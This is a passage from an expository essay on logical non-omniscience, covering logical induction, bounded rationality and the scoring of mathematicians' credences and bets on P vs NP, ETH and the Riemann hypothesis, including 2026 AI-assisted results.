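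Artemov and Kuznets then looked at theories that include the agent's reasons, using claims of the form "*t* is a reason for *F*", where *t* records how to get to *F*. Suppose that *s* is a reason to think that it is raining, and *t* is a reason to think that if it is raining, the match is off. The theory combines them into a longer reason, *t*·*s*, for thinking that the match is off. If a conclusion takes a thousand steps to reach, the reason for it has to record those steps, so the claim gets longer along with the proof. Artemov and Kuznets showed that such theories pass the test for claims that include reasons. The theories still fail it for plain claims of the form "the agent knows *F*".

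A later version of the test, from 2009, requires a way to find a short proof in polynomial time, not just the existence of one. For example, the claim that RSA-896 has a factor beginning with 6366 has a short proof, consisting of the two primes and their multiplication. But before Weis's calculation, nobody could have produced that proof without a great deal of work.

The test compares growth rates, so it also can't settle anything about a single claim such as Goldbach's conjecture. It is too easy to pass when the mathematics is easy. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, and an equation that states the product has only about 4*n* digits. A theory on which everyone knows every product, and nothing else, would therefore pass both versions of the test. Yet it would imply that duck_master woke up already knowing what 384384 × 20201 was. Including reasons doesn't fix this,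 because the lines of the long multiplication were a reason for the answer even before duck_master worked out any of them.

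## Rules for betting while the computation is unfinished

A bounded reasoner, an agent with limited time and memory, often has to bet before it has finished a calculation. Complexity theory may explain why the calculation is slow, but it doesn't determine which odds to accept in the meantime. Neither does Hacking's rule that a bettor must avoid bets that lose in every world it hasn't ruled out. Someone who hasn't computed a remote digit of pi could be 99% sure that it is a 7 without breaking the rule, though 10% seems far more sensible.

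The statistician I. J. Good called such credences dynamic probabilities, because they can change through thinking alone. In a 1977 paper he applied the idea to computer chess, where a program changes its estimate of a position as it searches further ahead, even though the pieces haven't moved. Similarly, checking one digit of the product could raise duck_master's credence from 60% to about 94%. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), we can't expect dynamic probabilities to follow the standard laws of probability, because following those laws takes computation. For example, a claim must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so the agent would first have to find out what implies the claim.

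In "Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements" (2004), the logician Haim Gaifman proposed applying the laws of probability locally. The agent considers a limited set of sentences, and its credences have to respect only the logical connections it can establish with its limited resources. Two equivalent sentences can then have different probabilities until the agent finds the connection between them. This allows ignorance, but the local laws alone don't favour 10% over 99% for the digit of pi.

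### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the most developed answer. It treats an agent's credences as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a credence of 0.6 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 60 cents. The agent sets new prices every day.

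A slow but reliable program, the prover, reports more and more theorems. For example, by day *n* it might have reported every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The agent must price sentences sensibly before the prover reaches them.

The theory uses worlds, much as Hacking did, to value shares in sentences that nobody has settled. A world is *plausible* on a given day if it obeys the truth-table rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes true every sentence the prover has reported by then. Until the prover has reported enough arithmetic, 384384 × 20201 is not 7764941184 in some plausible worlds.

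A *trader* is a rule that specifies, for each day, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. *Logical Induction* gives an example of a single day's orders. The trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. This costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. The value of the whole trade depends on the world:

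| World | Payout on the shares | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach's conjecture is true | $3 | $0.53 |
| 1 + 1 = 2, Goldbach's conjecture is false | $4 | $1.53 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach's conjecture is true | −$4 | −$6.47 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2, Goldbach's conjecture is false | −$3 | −$5.47 |

Once the prover has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, only the first two worlds are still plausible, and the trader has made money in both.

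A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, across every day and every world that is plausible on that day. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that some program can write out the trader's orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*, so traders are allowed more computing time on later days. An agent whose prices meet the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

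For example, suppose an agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover reports the sentence on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 on nine shares, which is the most it could have lost. From day 10 on, it gains 50 cents on each new share, so its gains have no limit. The same trader would exploit duck_master, gaining about 2.4 cents a day at odds of 40 to 1. A logical inductor may doubt that 1 + 1 = 2 for a while, but it can't keep the same doubt forever.

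A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never proves or disproves. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If the prover then proves that at least one of the two is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument, which required duck_master to be certain of the product before multiplying. A bookmaker in that argument could use any mathematical fact, but a trader can use only those it can work out in polynomial time. One sure loss also no longer shows that an agent is irrational. duck_master could have sold the ticket on the product for $600 and still met the criterion, as long as no trader could make unlimited money from them.

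Traders' orders must also depend continuously on the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. This prevents a version of the Copycat problem. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other price would make money at every price. If a continuous trader buys below 50 cents and sells above it, its purchases must shrink to zero as the price rises towards 50 cents, so there is some price at which it doesn't trade.

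### How the algorithm finds its prices

*Logical Induction* also gives an algorithm that meets the criterion. It works in four steps:

1. **List the traders.** The algorithm goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial time limit. If the program produces valid orders for the day within its limit, the algorithm uses them, and otherwise that trader does nothing. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list.
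2. **Give them budgets.** The algorithm makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down each copy's orders so that the copy cannot lose more than its budget in any plausible world. A copy whose budget is large enough trades exactly as the original would.
3. **Combine them into one firm.** The firm adds up the orders of all the copies, but multiplies those of the *k*th trader with budget *b* by 1/2<sup>*k*+*b*</sup>. The *k*th trader joins on day *k*, so the firm only has to deal with finitely many traders each day.
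4. **Set prices against the firm.** The algorithm looks for prices at which the firm's orders on day *n* would gain at most 1/2<sup>*n*</sup> dollars in any world.

The last step is possible because the orders are continuous. Suppose each sentence's price is raised by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowered by the number it would sell, while staying between $0 and $1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices is unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

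The firm can gain at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and so on, for a total of less than $1. The weights ensure that its members together never lose more than $2. If some trader on the list exploited the market, the firm would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, minus at most $2 for the other members' losses. The firm's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

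### A distant digit of pi

A small version of such a market shows how the price of a claim about a digit of pi can reach 10 cents without anyone computing that digit. Let *X* be the claim that a certain very distant digit of pi is a 7. Suppose there are only two traders, Half and Tenth, who each start with $1. Half treats every claim of this kind as 50% likely, and Tenth treats it as 10% likely. Before betting on *X*, they bet on claims about other digits, one a day, and the prover settles each claim before the next day.

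Suppose both traders size their bets by a standard rule. After each claim, a trader's money is multiplied by the probability it gave to the actual result, divided by the market's probability for that result. Their orders cancel out when the price is the average of 50 cents and 10 cents, weighted by how much money each trader has. On day 1 that is 30 cents. If the first claim is false, Half's dollar becomes 0.5/0.7 dollars, or 71 cents, and Tenth's becomes 0.9/0.7 dollars, or $1.29. The next day's price is therefore closer to 10 cents.

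| Day | Other claims settled so far | Half's money | Tenth's money | Price of *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $1.00 | $1.00 | 30.0 cents |
| 2 | 1, false | $0.71 | $1.29 | 24.3 cents |
| 4 | 3, all false | $0.29 | $1.71 | 15.9 cents |
| 5 | 4, one true | $0.92 | $1.08 | 28.5 cents |
| 11 | 10, one true | $0.05 | $1.95 | 11.0 cents |
| 21 | 20, two true | less than 1 cent | almost $2 | 10.0 cents |

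The price then stays near 10 cents while the prover works on *X*. Suppose the prover reports on day 1,000 that the digit is a 2. A trader that reads the reports can now sell shares of *X* without risk. If the price stayed at even 1 cent, that trader could sell a share every day and gain without limit, so the price has to fall towards 0. If the digit had been a 7, the price would have risen towards $1 for the same reason.

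The full algorithm includes every efficient trader, so it includes any that could predict the digits. A trader can compute the *n*th digit of pi in polynomial time, and so by day *n*, which means claims about those digits would soon have prices near $0 or $1. *Logical Induction* therefore uses more distant digits, at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. On the usual definition, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number far too long to write out.

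The theorem behind the example applies to a list of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, each of which can be proved or disproved from the axioms. Suppose the sentences are true with a long-run frequency of *p*, and no efficient strategy, even one that uses the prices, can pick out infinitely many of them that are true with a different frequency. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches *p*. For Ackermann's digits of pi, the price approaches 10 cents, assuming that no such strategy can predict the digits. Savage's bettor can therefore have sensible odds on a remote digit without first computing it.

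By the betting test, a logical inductor doesn't know whether *X* is true while the price is near 10 cents, because a seller at that price accepts odds of only 9 to 1 against *X*. The inductor knows the answer once the prover has settled the claim and the price has moved far enough.

### What the theorems imply for knowing

*Logical Induction* derives its other results from the same criterion, usually by describing a trader that would get rich if the result were false. For example, the price of every sentence converges to a fixed value. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never holding more than one share. So if we fix the odds for the betting test, its result for any one sentence eventually stops changing, unless the price converges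 to exactly the threshold.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and are $1 for every sentence the axioms prove and $0 for every sentence they refute. Every theorem therefore eventually passes the betting test, however long the odds.

This is logical omniscience about everything provable, but the agent never reaches it. On any given day, the algorithm gives a price above zero to only finitely many sentences, so by the betting test the agent knows only finitely many theorems. No program could compute the limiting prices directly, because they meet the more lenient of the two standards that Mercier and colleagues compare, and no computable credences can meet that standard.

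The limiting price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is strictly between $0 and $1. If the price approached $0, a trader with $1 to spend could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It could buy any number of shares without risking more than $1, and since the prover never refutes the sentence, there would always be a plausible world in which they all paid out.

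This means that an agent could know each instance of a general law at any odds but never know the law itself at sufficiently long odds. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it. The price of each instance, such as "100 is the sum of two primes", would approach $1. The price of the conjecture itself would stay below some limit less than $1, however many even numbers the prover checked. Gaifman suggested in 1964 that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as the agent sees all its instances. *Logical Induction* notes that no computable method can both satisfy this condition and be coherent in the limit.

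### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Being right in the limit is easy, since an agent could price every sentence at $0 and raise the price to $1 when the prover reports it. The more impressive results concern what a logical inductor learns before the prover reports a sentence.

Suppose a program can efficiently list sentences that are all theorems. Then the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches $1, however long its proof is. Otherwise, the price would be below, say, 99 cents infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait until the prover confirmed the sentence, collect at least a cent of profit, and start again. The wait might be enormous, but the trader risks only about a dollar at a time.

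For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 when given the number *n*" is quick to write down for any *n*, and the prover can confirm it by running the program. This might take a billion days for the fiftieth number and far longer for the next. The inductor will still learn the pattern and, from some point on, be confident about the *n*th sentence by day *n*. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims after verifying many of them, even when he could not prove the later ones.

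By the betting test, the inductor then knows settled truths that it hasn't computed. This seems acceptable, because people also know many things from a pattern that has never failed. But it means that betting heavily on a mathematical truth is a poor sign that someone has worked it out.

The theorem also fits Aaronson's idea that much knowledge is the ability to answer a whole family of questions. If a program writes out a correct multiplication every day, using longer numbers each time, the inductor will eventually bet on each new product at any odds we choose. But the theorem allows a finite number of exceptions, and 384384 × 20201 might be one of them. Parikh's complaint that complexity theory doesn't help with single questions also applies to this theorem.

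Prices also come to fit the logical relationships between claims before anyone knows which claims are true. The *n*th distant digit of pi has exactly one value from 0 to 9, so by day *n* the prices of the ten claims that it is 0, 1, 2 and so on will add up to nearly $1. Similarly, if a program lists groups of seven sentences, with exactly three provable in each group, the prices in each new group will come to add up to about $3, even if the inductor can't identify which three are provable. This is a limited kind of closure, in which the inductor's bets come to reflect what follows from what, as long as an efficient program can list the connections one after another.

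### Whether the prices are right on average

Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. For a logical inductor, the corresponding result applies to any efficiently written list of sentences that the axioms prove or disprove. It covers the cases where the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* was between two given values, such as 79 and 81 cents. (The formal version counts cases near the edges only partly, so that the count varies continuously with the price.) If there are infinitely many such cases, the proportion of true sentences among them either converges to a value between 79% and 81% or, without converging, comes arbitrarily close to that range again and again.

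The last clause is needed because some sentences are true or false together. For example, a list might consist of runs of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, where all the sentences in a run are true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. Each run depends on a different digit. An agent that can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. If the run of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that run will be true. If the next run is false, the proportion will fall to 10% or less by the end of it. The 50-cent prices were sensible throughout, but they would have looked terrible at the end of either run.

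Calibration alone is a weak requirement. An agent could meet it by pricing sentences it was sure of at 80 cents to make up for mistakes on others. *Logical Induction* therefore proves a stronger result, which rules out any bias that settles to a steady value and that an efficient strategy could detect.

Suppose the betting test uses odds of 40 to 1. Of the sentences that a logical inductor prices at 97.6 cents or more, calibration allows up to about one in 41 to be false in the long run. The inductor doesn't know the false ones, but it can give a true sentence and a false one the same price, so it can't always tell from its own confidence which sentences it knows.

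*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version of the theory, adds that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Their prices for sentences about their own current prices, and so about their own confidence, become accurate. They also expect their later prices to be better than their present ones.

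### What the criterion does not guarantee

These theorems guarantee that an inductor learns each pattern after some finite number of days, but they don't specify how many, and it could take far longer than the age of the universe. Changing the prices on any finite number of days also doesn't affect whether an agent meets the criterion. An agent could price every sentence at 0 on day 23, or give nonsensical prices for the first trillion days, and still be a logical inductor. So the criterion places no constraint on what duck_master should have bet on one particular morning.

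While the computation is unfinished, an inductor can fail at very simple logic. On day 17, it might price sentence A at 1 cent and the sentence "A and B" at 12 cents. Elga and Rayo wanted to rule out this mistake for anyone who understands the word "and". By the betting test, such an agent could know that A and B are both true without knowing that A is true.

A better algorithm couldn't supply the missing dates in general. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level below $1, such as 99 cents, and compute a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a day on which the price is too low for a theorem. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below $1, so the second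 search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can compute these dates.

This argument covers all sentences of arithmetic together. For multiplication alone, doing the multiplication is an easy way to guarantee a date. The problem in that case is that the algorithm is very inefficient. It finds prices by trying one set of fractions after another, and it may take a very long time to include a useful trader. If traders are listed in order of program length, a program 100 binary digits long has around 10<sup>30</sup> others ahead of it, so it joins only after about that many days. Even then, its weight in the firm is almost nothing. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that the algorithm is impractical and presents it as a theoretical result.

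*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and doesn't provide useful estimates of how much computation a task will require. Someone who wants to know whether an attacker could factor an encryption key this year needs both the limit and the estimate.

The theory also doesn't determine which prices amount to knowledge. Consider the claim that two distant digits of pi are not both 7s. If the digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor will learn to price such claims at about 99 cents. Almost all of them are true, and each true one passes the betting test at 40 to 1, even though the inductor hasn't worked out either digit. This is the lottery problem again, and it arises even though the inductor prices its bets well, so better betting doesn't repair the test.

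In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) develops a different model of fair bets on unproven mathematical statements, which also considers traders with limited computing resources. MacFie connects it to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, in which mathematicians might one day publish a result together with a very high probability that it is true and an estimate of what it would cost to remove the remaining doubt. MacFie says such probabilities would be partly subjective. Logical inductors have a similar problem, because two of them can meet the criterion and still give very different prices on the same day.

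### From prices to choices

Savage wanted to know when computing the digit is worth the effort for a bettor. A logical inductor doesn't answer that question, because it assigns prices to sentences without determining which ones are worth thinking about. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from choices instead. Its agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict the reward for taking it. Roughly, a rational agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that reliably yield the high rewards they predict.

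For example, suppose that every day an agent can take either 15 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if a new distant digit of pi is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts that it will pay 50 cents on average. When the agent tests this hypothesis, the ticket pays only about 10 cents on average, so the agent stops relying on the hypothesis, although it must still test it now and then. Another hypothesis recommends the 15 cents and correctly predicts that payoff, so the agent learns to follow it.

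The same approach can account for the cost of thinking if computing is one of the options. Suppose Savage's bettor repeatedly faces the $10 bet on a remote digit, where a guess is worth $1, and can pay $4 to have a machine compute the digit first. A hypothesis that recommends paying for the computation and predicts a net gain of $6 will prove accurate, so the agent will learn from experience to follow it, without needing to be certain of the digit in advance. As with logical induction, however, the requirement applies to an endless series of decisions, so an agent can satisfy it and still choose badly on any particular day.

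An agent may then accept long odds because similar bets have paid well before, without having any view about the particular sentence. If it accepts a bet on 384384 × 20201 = 7764941184, an observer would learn that it has a good policy for such bets, which is weaker evidence that it knows the product.

Oesterheld and colleagues give another reason to drop logical omniscience: it leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings contain a description of the agent, much as the Copycat program did for credences. This happens in games because each player tries to predict the others' moves. The paper proves a folk theorem about which strategies their agents can settle on when they play against each other. Folk theorems in game theory usually show that repeated play can lead to many outcomes, including cooperation, as long as each player does at least as well as it could guarantee by itself.

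Logical uncertainty also matters for programs that can read each other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. If a version with limited time doesn't find a proof, it treats an opponent whose cooperation it has almost proved the same way as one it has no reason to trust. The survey presents logical induction as one way to assign something like a probability to the unproved claim. A program could then cooperate when this value was high enough, but it would still have to choose the threshold, and it would have no guarantee that the value was a good estimate at any given time.

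## How people and language models answer and bet on mathematics

A logical inductor learns as the prover settles an endless series of claims. Mathematicians get far less feedback, and someone with a view on a famous open problem may never find out whether it was right. Many have stated their views anyway, in polls, tables of probabilities and bets. In the autumn of 2026, proofs settled several of these problems.

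### Opinions on P versus NP

The best-documented opinions are about whether P equals NP. The computer scientist William Gasarch polled theorists on this question in 2002, 2012 and 2019. The first poll received 100 replies, and 61 of them said that P and NP differ (Gasarch 2002). The second received 152 replies and the third 124, according to Gasarch's post *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019) on the blog Computational Complexity. By 2019 about 80% of respondents said that P and NP differ, as did 99% of those who had thought about the problem a lot.

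In the first poll, 79 people also gave a date by which they expected the question to be settled. Five expected an answer by 2009 and another 12 by 2019. The question is still open, so all 17 were wrong. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson declined to name a date and said he was unsure even whether to think in decades, centuries or millennia.

Gasarch's polls are a version of the answering test, and we can learn little from their percentages about how sure anyone is. If every theorist were 80% sure that P and NP differ, they would all give that answer and the poll would show 100%. The poll would show 80% if four fifths of them were certain that P and NP differ and the rest were certain that P and NP are equal.

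The complexity theorist Ryan Williams instead gave credences for a list of open conjectures in "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity". As *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) notes, he gave only 80% to P ≠ NP, and 50% to a conjecture about two classes of problems that shallow circuits can solve. He said the numbers were not too rigorous and that the comparisons between problems mattered more. Fortnow replied on the blog Computational Complexity (2018) that the remaining 20% for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high".

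Fortnow and Williams both answer that P and NP differ. If they are right, both pass the answering test, as do most of the people Gasarch polled. At a threshold of 40 to 1, Fortnow presumably passes the betting test too, but Williams does not, because a credence of 80% supports odds of only 4 to 1. Yet neither has a proof, and they have seen much the same evidence.

People disagree about whether anyone could know something like P ≠ NP without a proof. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, warns against "too much skepticism" and tends to agree with Aaronson's remark that scientists in other fields would by now have declared P ≠ NP a law of nature. Dick Lipton, an accomplished complexity theorist, recommends agnosticism, according to Aaronson's *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*. In a note in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives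 two reasons for believing P ≠ NP. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method for one of the hardest NP problems and failed. The second is that such a method would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which would be remarkable. Gasarch finds the second more compelling but says that neither is a proof.

Even without a proof, people can sometimes do better than judgement by calculating the odds that a claim is true. Kurt Gödel gave the example of the claim that, for every *n*, at least one digit of pi between the *n*th and the *n*²th is not zero. For *n* = 10, an exception would need 89 zeros in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 10<sup>89</sup> if the digits behave as though they were random, and the probability shrinks as *n* grows. Nobody has a comparable calculation for P ≠ NP, so Williams and Fortnow had to rely on judgement.

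### A conjecture that turned out to be false

Some of these judgements faced a hard test in October 2026. The problem 3-SAT asks whether *n* variables can each be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", with three variables in each. Trying every combination takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is that every method for 3-SAT needs about 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so better methods can reduce the exponent only so far. The strong version, SETH, concerns longer conditions. It is the hypothesis that for any fraction, however small, no method can cut the exponent *n* by that fraction once the conditions are long enough.

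Both are false. Fortnow's post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's algorithm, whose running time is, apart from less important factors, 2 to the power of a constant times

*n* × (log log *n*) / √(log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. This refutes ETH, and also SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered. Two researchers soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later.

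The fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536, and it falls to 1/2 only when *n* is 2<sup>256</sup>, a number with 78 digits. So the bound implies almost nothing about any list of conditions that a person or computer could write down. Because ETH was a claim about growth, someone could have been wrong about it and still have answered every 3-SAT problem they met correctly.

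Anyone who would have bet on ETH at 40 to 1 before October was confident in it but did not know it, because nobody can know something false. Williams had been more careful, giving ETH 70% and SETH 25% in his table. A common way to score such forecasts is to add up the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

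| Claim | Williams's credence | Score | Score for 50-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 70% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| SETH | 25% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

On average, Williams did slightly worse than someone who had tossed a coin for both claims, but two related claims are far too few to judge anyone by. SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, so for his credences to be coherent, they should not fall in that order. His credences of 25%, 70% and 80% meet this requirement.

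The two tests also give different results for SETH. If someone had asked Williams whether it was true, he would presumably have said no, which was the right answer. But his 75% credence that it was false supports odds of only 3 to 1, so he failed the betting test. The betting test seems to give the better result, since he thought there was a one in four chance that he was wrong.

What happened to ETH should also make people somewhat less sure of P ≠ NP, though it is unclear by how much. Gasarch's first reason, that many people had tried and failed, also applied to ETH and proved unreliable there. His second reason holds up better. Fortnow points out that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A related expectation turned out to be right in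 November, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Researchers had treated this algebraic relative of P ≠ NP as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s.

The refutation also undermined conclusions that people had drawn from ETH, such as that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances among *n* people takes exponential time. Fortnow notes that the failure of ETH does not make such conclusions false. If this one is true, a theorist who believed it only because of ETH could have passed both tests in September and failed both in November. It is hard to believe that the theorist knew it in September, when the only reason for believing it was a false hypothesis.

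### Two wagers

In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated what he said was a proof that P and NP differ. Aaronson announced that he would pay Deolalikar $200,000 of his own money if the proof won the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for solving the problem. Experts soon found serious gaps in the proof, and Aaronson kept his money.

Aaronson firmly believes that P ≠ NP, and his offer was a bet against one proof of it. Nobody staked anything against him, so he could lose $200,000 and win nothing. Taken literally, the formula for implied probability gives odds of 200,000 to 0 and a credence of exactly 1 that the proof was wrong. The sensible explanation is that he gained something other than money, since the offer let him tell people what he thought without having to find the error first. If this was worth $1,000 to him, the offer made sense as long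 as he gave the proof less than a 1 in 200 chance of being right. An observer can't work out his credence without knowing what it was worth to him.

The mathematicians Noga Alon and Peter Sarnak are said to have made the other wager, in which both sides had stakes, at a conference in the late 1980s. It concerned networks in which every point has the same number of connections. Some of these, called Ramanujan graphs, are as well connected as large networks of this kind can be, by a standard measure. Alon bet that almost all randomly chosen networks of this kind would be Ramanujan graphs, and Sarnak bet that almost none would. Both were wrong, since Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau proved in December 2024 that the proportion is about 69%.

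Each man had a strong argument. Random networks are usually very well connected, which favoured Alon, but Sarnak knew that constructing even a few Ramanujan graphs had taken deep number theory. If an examiner had offered only the two sides of their bet, both men would have looked confident about a question that neither had answered correctly. The betting test depends on which outcomes the examiner lists, and for an open problem the examiner may not know which to include.

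### The Riemann hypothesis before and after its proof

duck_master did list three outcomes for the Riemann hypothesis in 2021, and gave them 70%, 20% and 10%. Levent Alpöge released his proof on November 20, 2026, so it is now possible to score those odds in the same way as Williams's:

| What might have happened | Score for 70/20/10 | Score for equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves it | 0.14 | 0.67 |
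| Someone refutes it | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| Someone shows that the axioms don't decide it | 1.34 | 0.67 |

The first row shows what happened. (The score assumes that Alpöge's proof can be carried out in ZFC, the axioms duck_master had in mind. The proof as written uses a slightly stronger logic.) The score is good, but partly by luck. Someone with these credences should have expected 0.46, the average of the three scores weighted by 70%, 20% and 10%.

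One forecast also can't show whether duck_master is well calibrated, because with a single claim, the share that comes true can only be 0% or 100%. Someone who had put 99% on a proof would have scored better, but might say 99% about everything. We would learn little even from ten claims, because a perfectly calibrated person who gives each of ten independent claims 70% will see exactly seven of them come true only about 27% of the time. Open problems also tend to have linked answers, as ETH and SETH did, so ten of them may provide less evidence than ten independent trials.

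In 2021, duck_master failed both tests for knowing the Riemann hypothesis, but only because of modesty. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes an 1859 passage in which Bernhard Riemann called the hypothesis "very probable". If someone had asked Riemann whether it was true, he might well have said yes and passed the answering test. Anyone in 2021 who would have said yes and also bet on it at 40 to 1 passed both tests. The definition therefore implies that such people knew the Riemann hypothesis while it was an open problem.

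Aaronson also tells a story that makes a sharper counterexample. Before boarding a ship that he feared might sink, the mathematician G. H. Hardy sent his colleagues a message claiming to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that the ship had sunk, the colleagues had believed him, and the hypothesis is true. They would have answered correctly and bet heavily for the rest of their lives, but they would not have known that the hypothesis was true, because they believed it only on the strength of a false report.

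People could also be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true without expecting a proof soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a resolution around 2035. One reader of Aaronson's blog won a one-penny bet that it would come by the end of 2027.

Confidence in the proof rose within days of the announcement. Alpöge had published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Aaronson wrote the same day that he was "not 100% sure" but was betting that the proof would stand. He pointed out that bugs had previously let Lean accept a proof that 0 = 1, but no AI result with a Lean certificate had ever needed to be retracted. *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly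 True'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by the next day Andrew Sutherland of MIT had rebuilt the proof on his own computer and put the chance of a problem at "approximately zero". The day after that, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) still answered its title question with "Probably".

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why its writers had "full confidence". They made four checks:

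1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code, and all got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
4. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof that they cannot accept a false one.

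Confidence in a computer-checked proof of 17 million lines can be nearly as high as confidence in the checker, because a checker with no relevant bug is right about every line. Several separately written checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Long chains are much less reliable when mistakes are independent. For example, 28 independent facts, each at odds of 40 to 1, are only about 50% likely to be all true. If a person checked all 17 million lines and independently made one undetected mistake per million on average, the chance of making no mistakes would be about 1 in 24 million.

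By both tests, many people have known since late November that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They looked the answer up, much as duck_master got the product from a calculator. Hardly any of them could say why it is true, because the written explanation is, Häggström reports, more than 250,000 pages long. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. They will have learned a great deal by then, but they will still give the same answer to "Is it true?", and their odds will hardly change. To detect the difference, an examiner would have to ask other questions, such as how the main steps of the proof fit together.

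### What language models answer

Language models are convenient subjects for both tests. An examiner can ask one model the same question a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier attempts, and can set how long it reasons and which tools it may use. The same choices decided whether duck_master knew the product. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2025 will call the Riemann hypothesis an open problem, unless the examiner lets it search the web.

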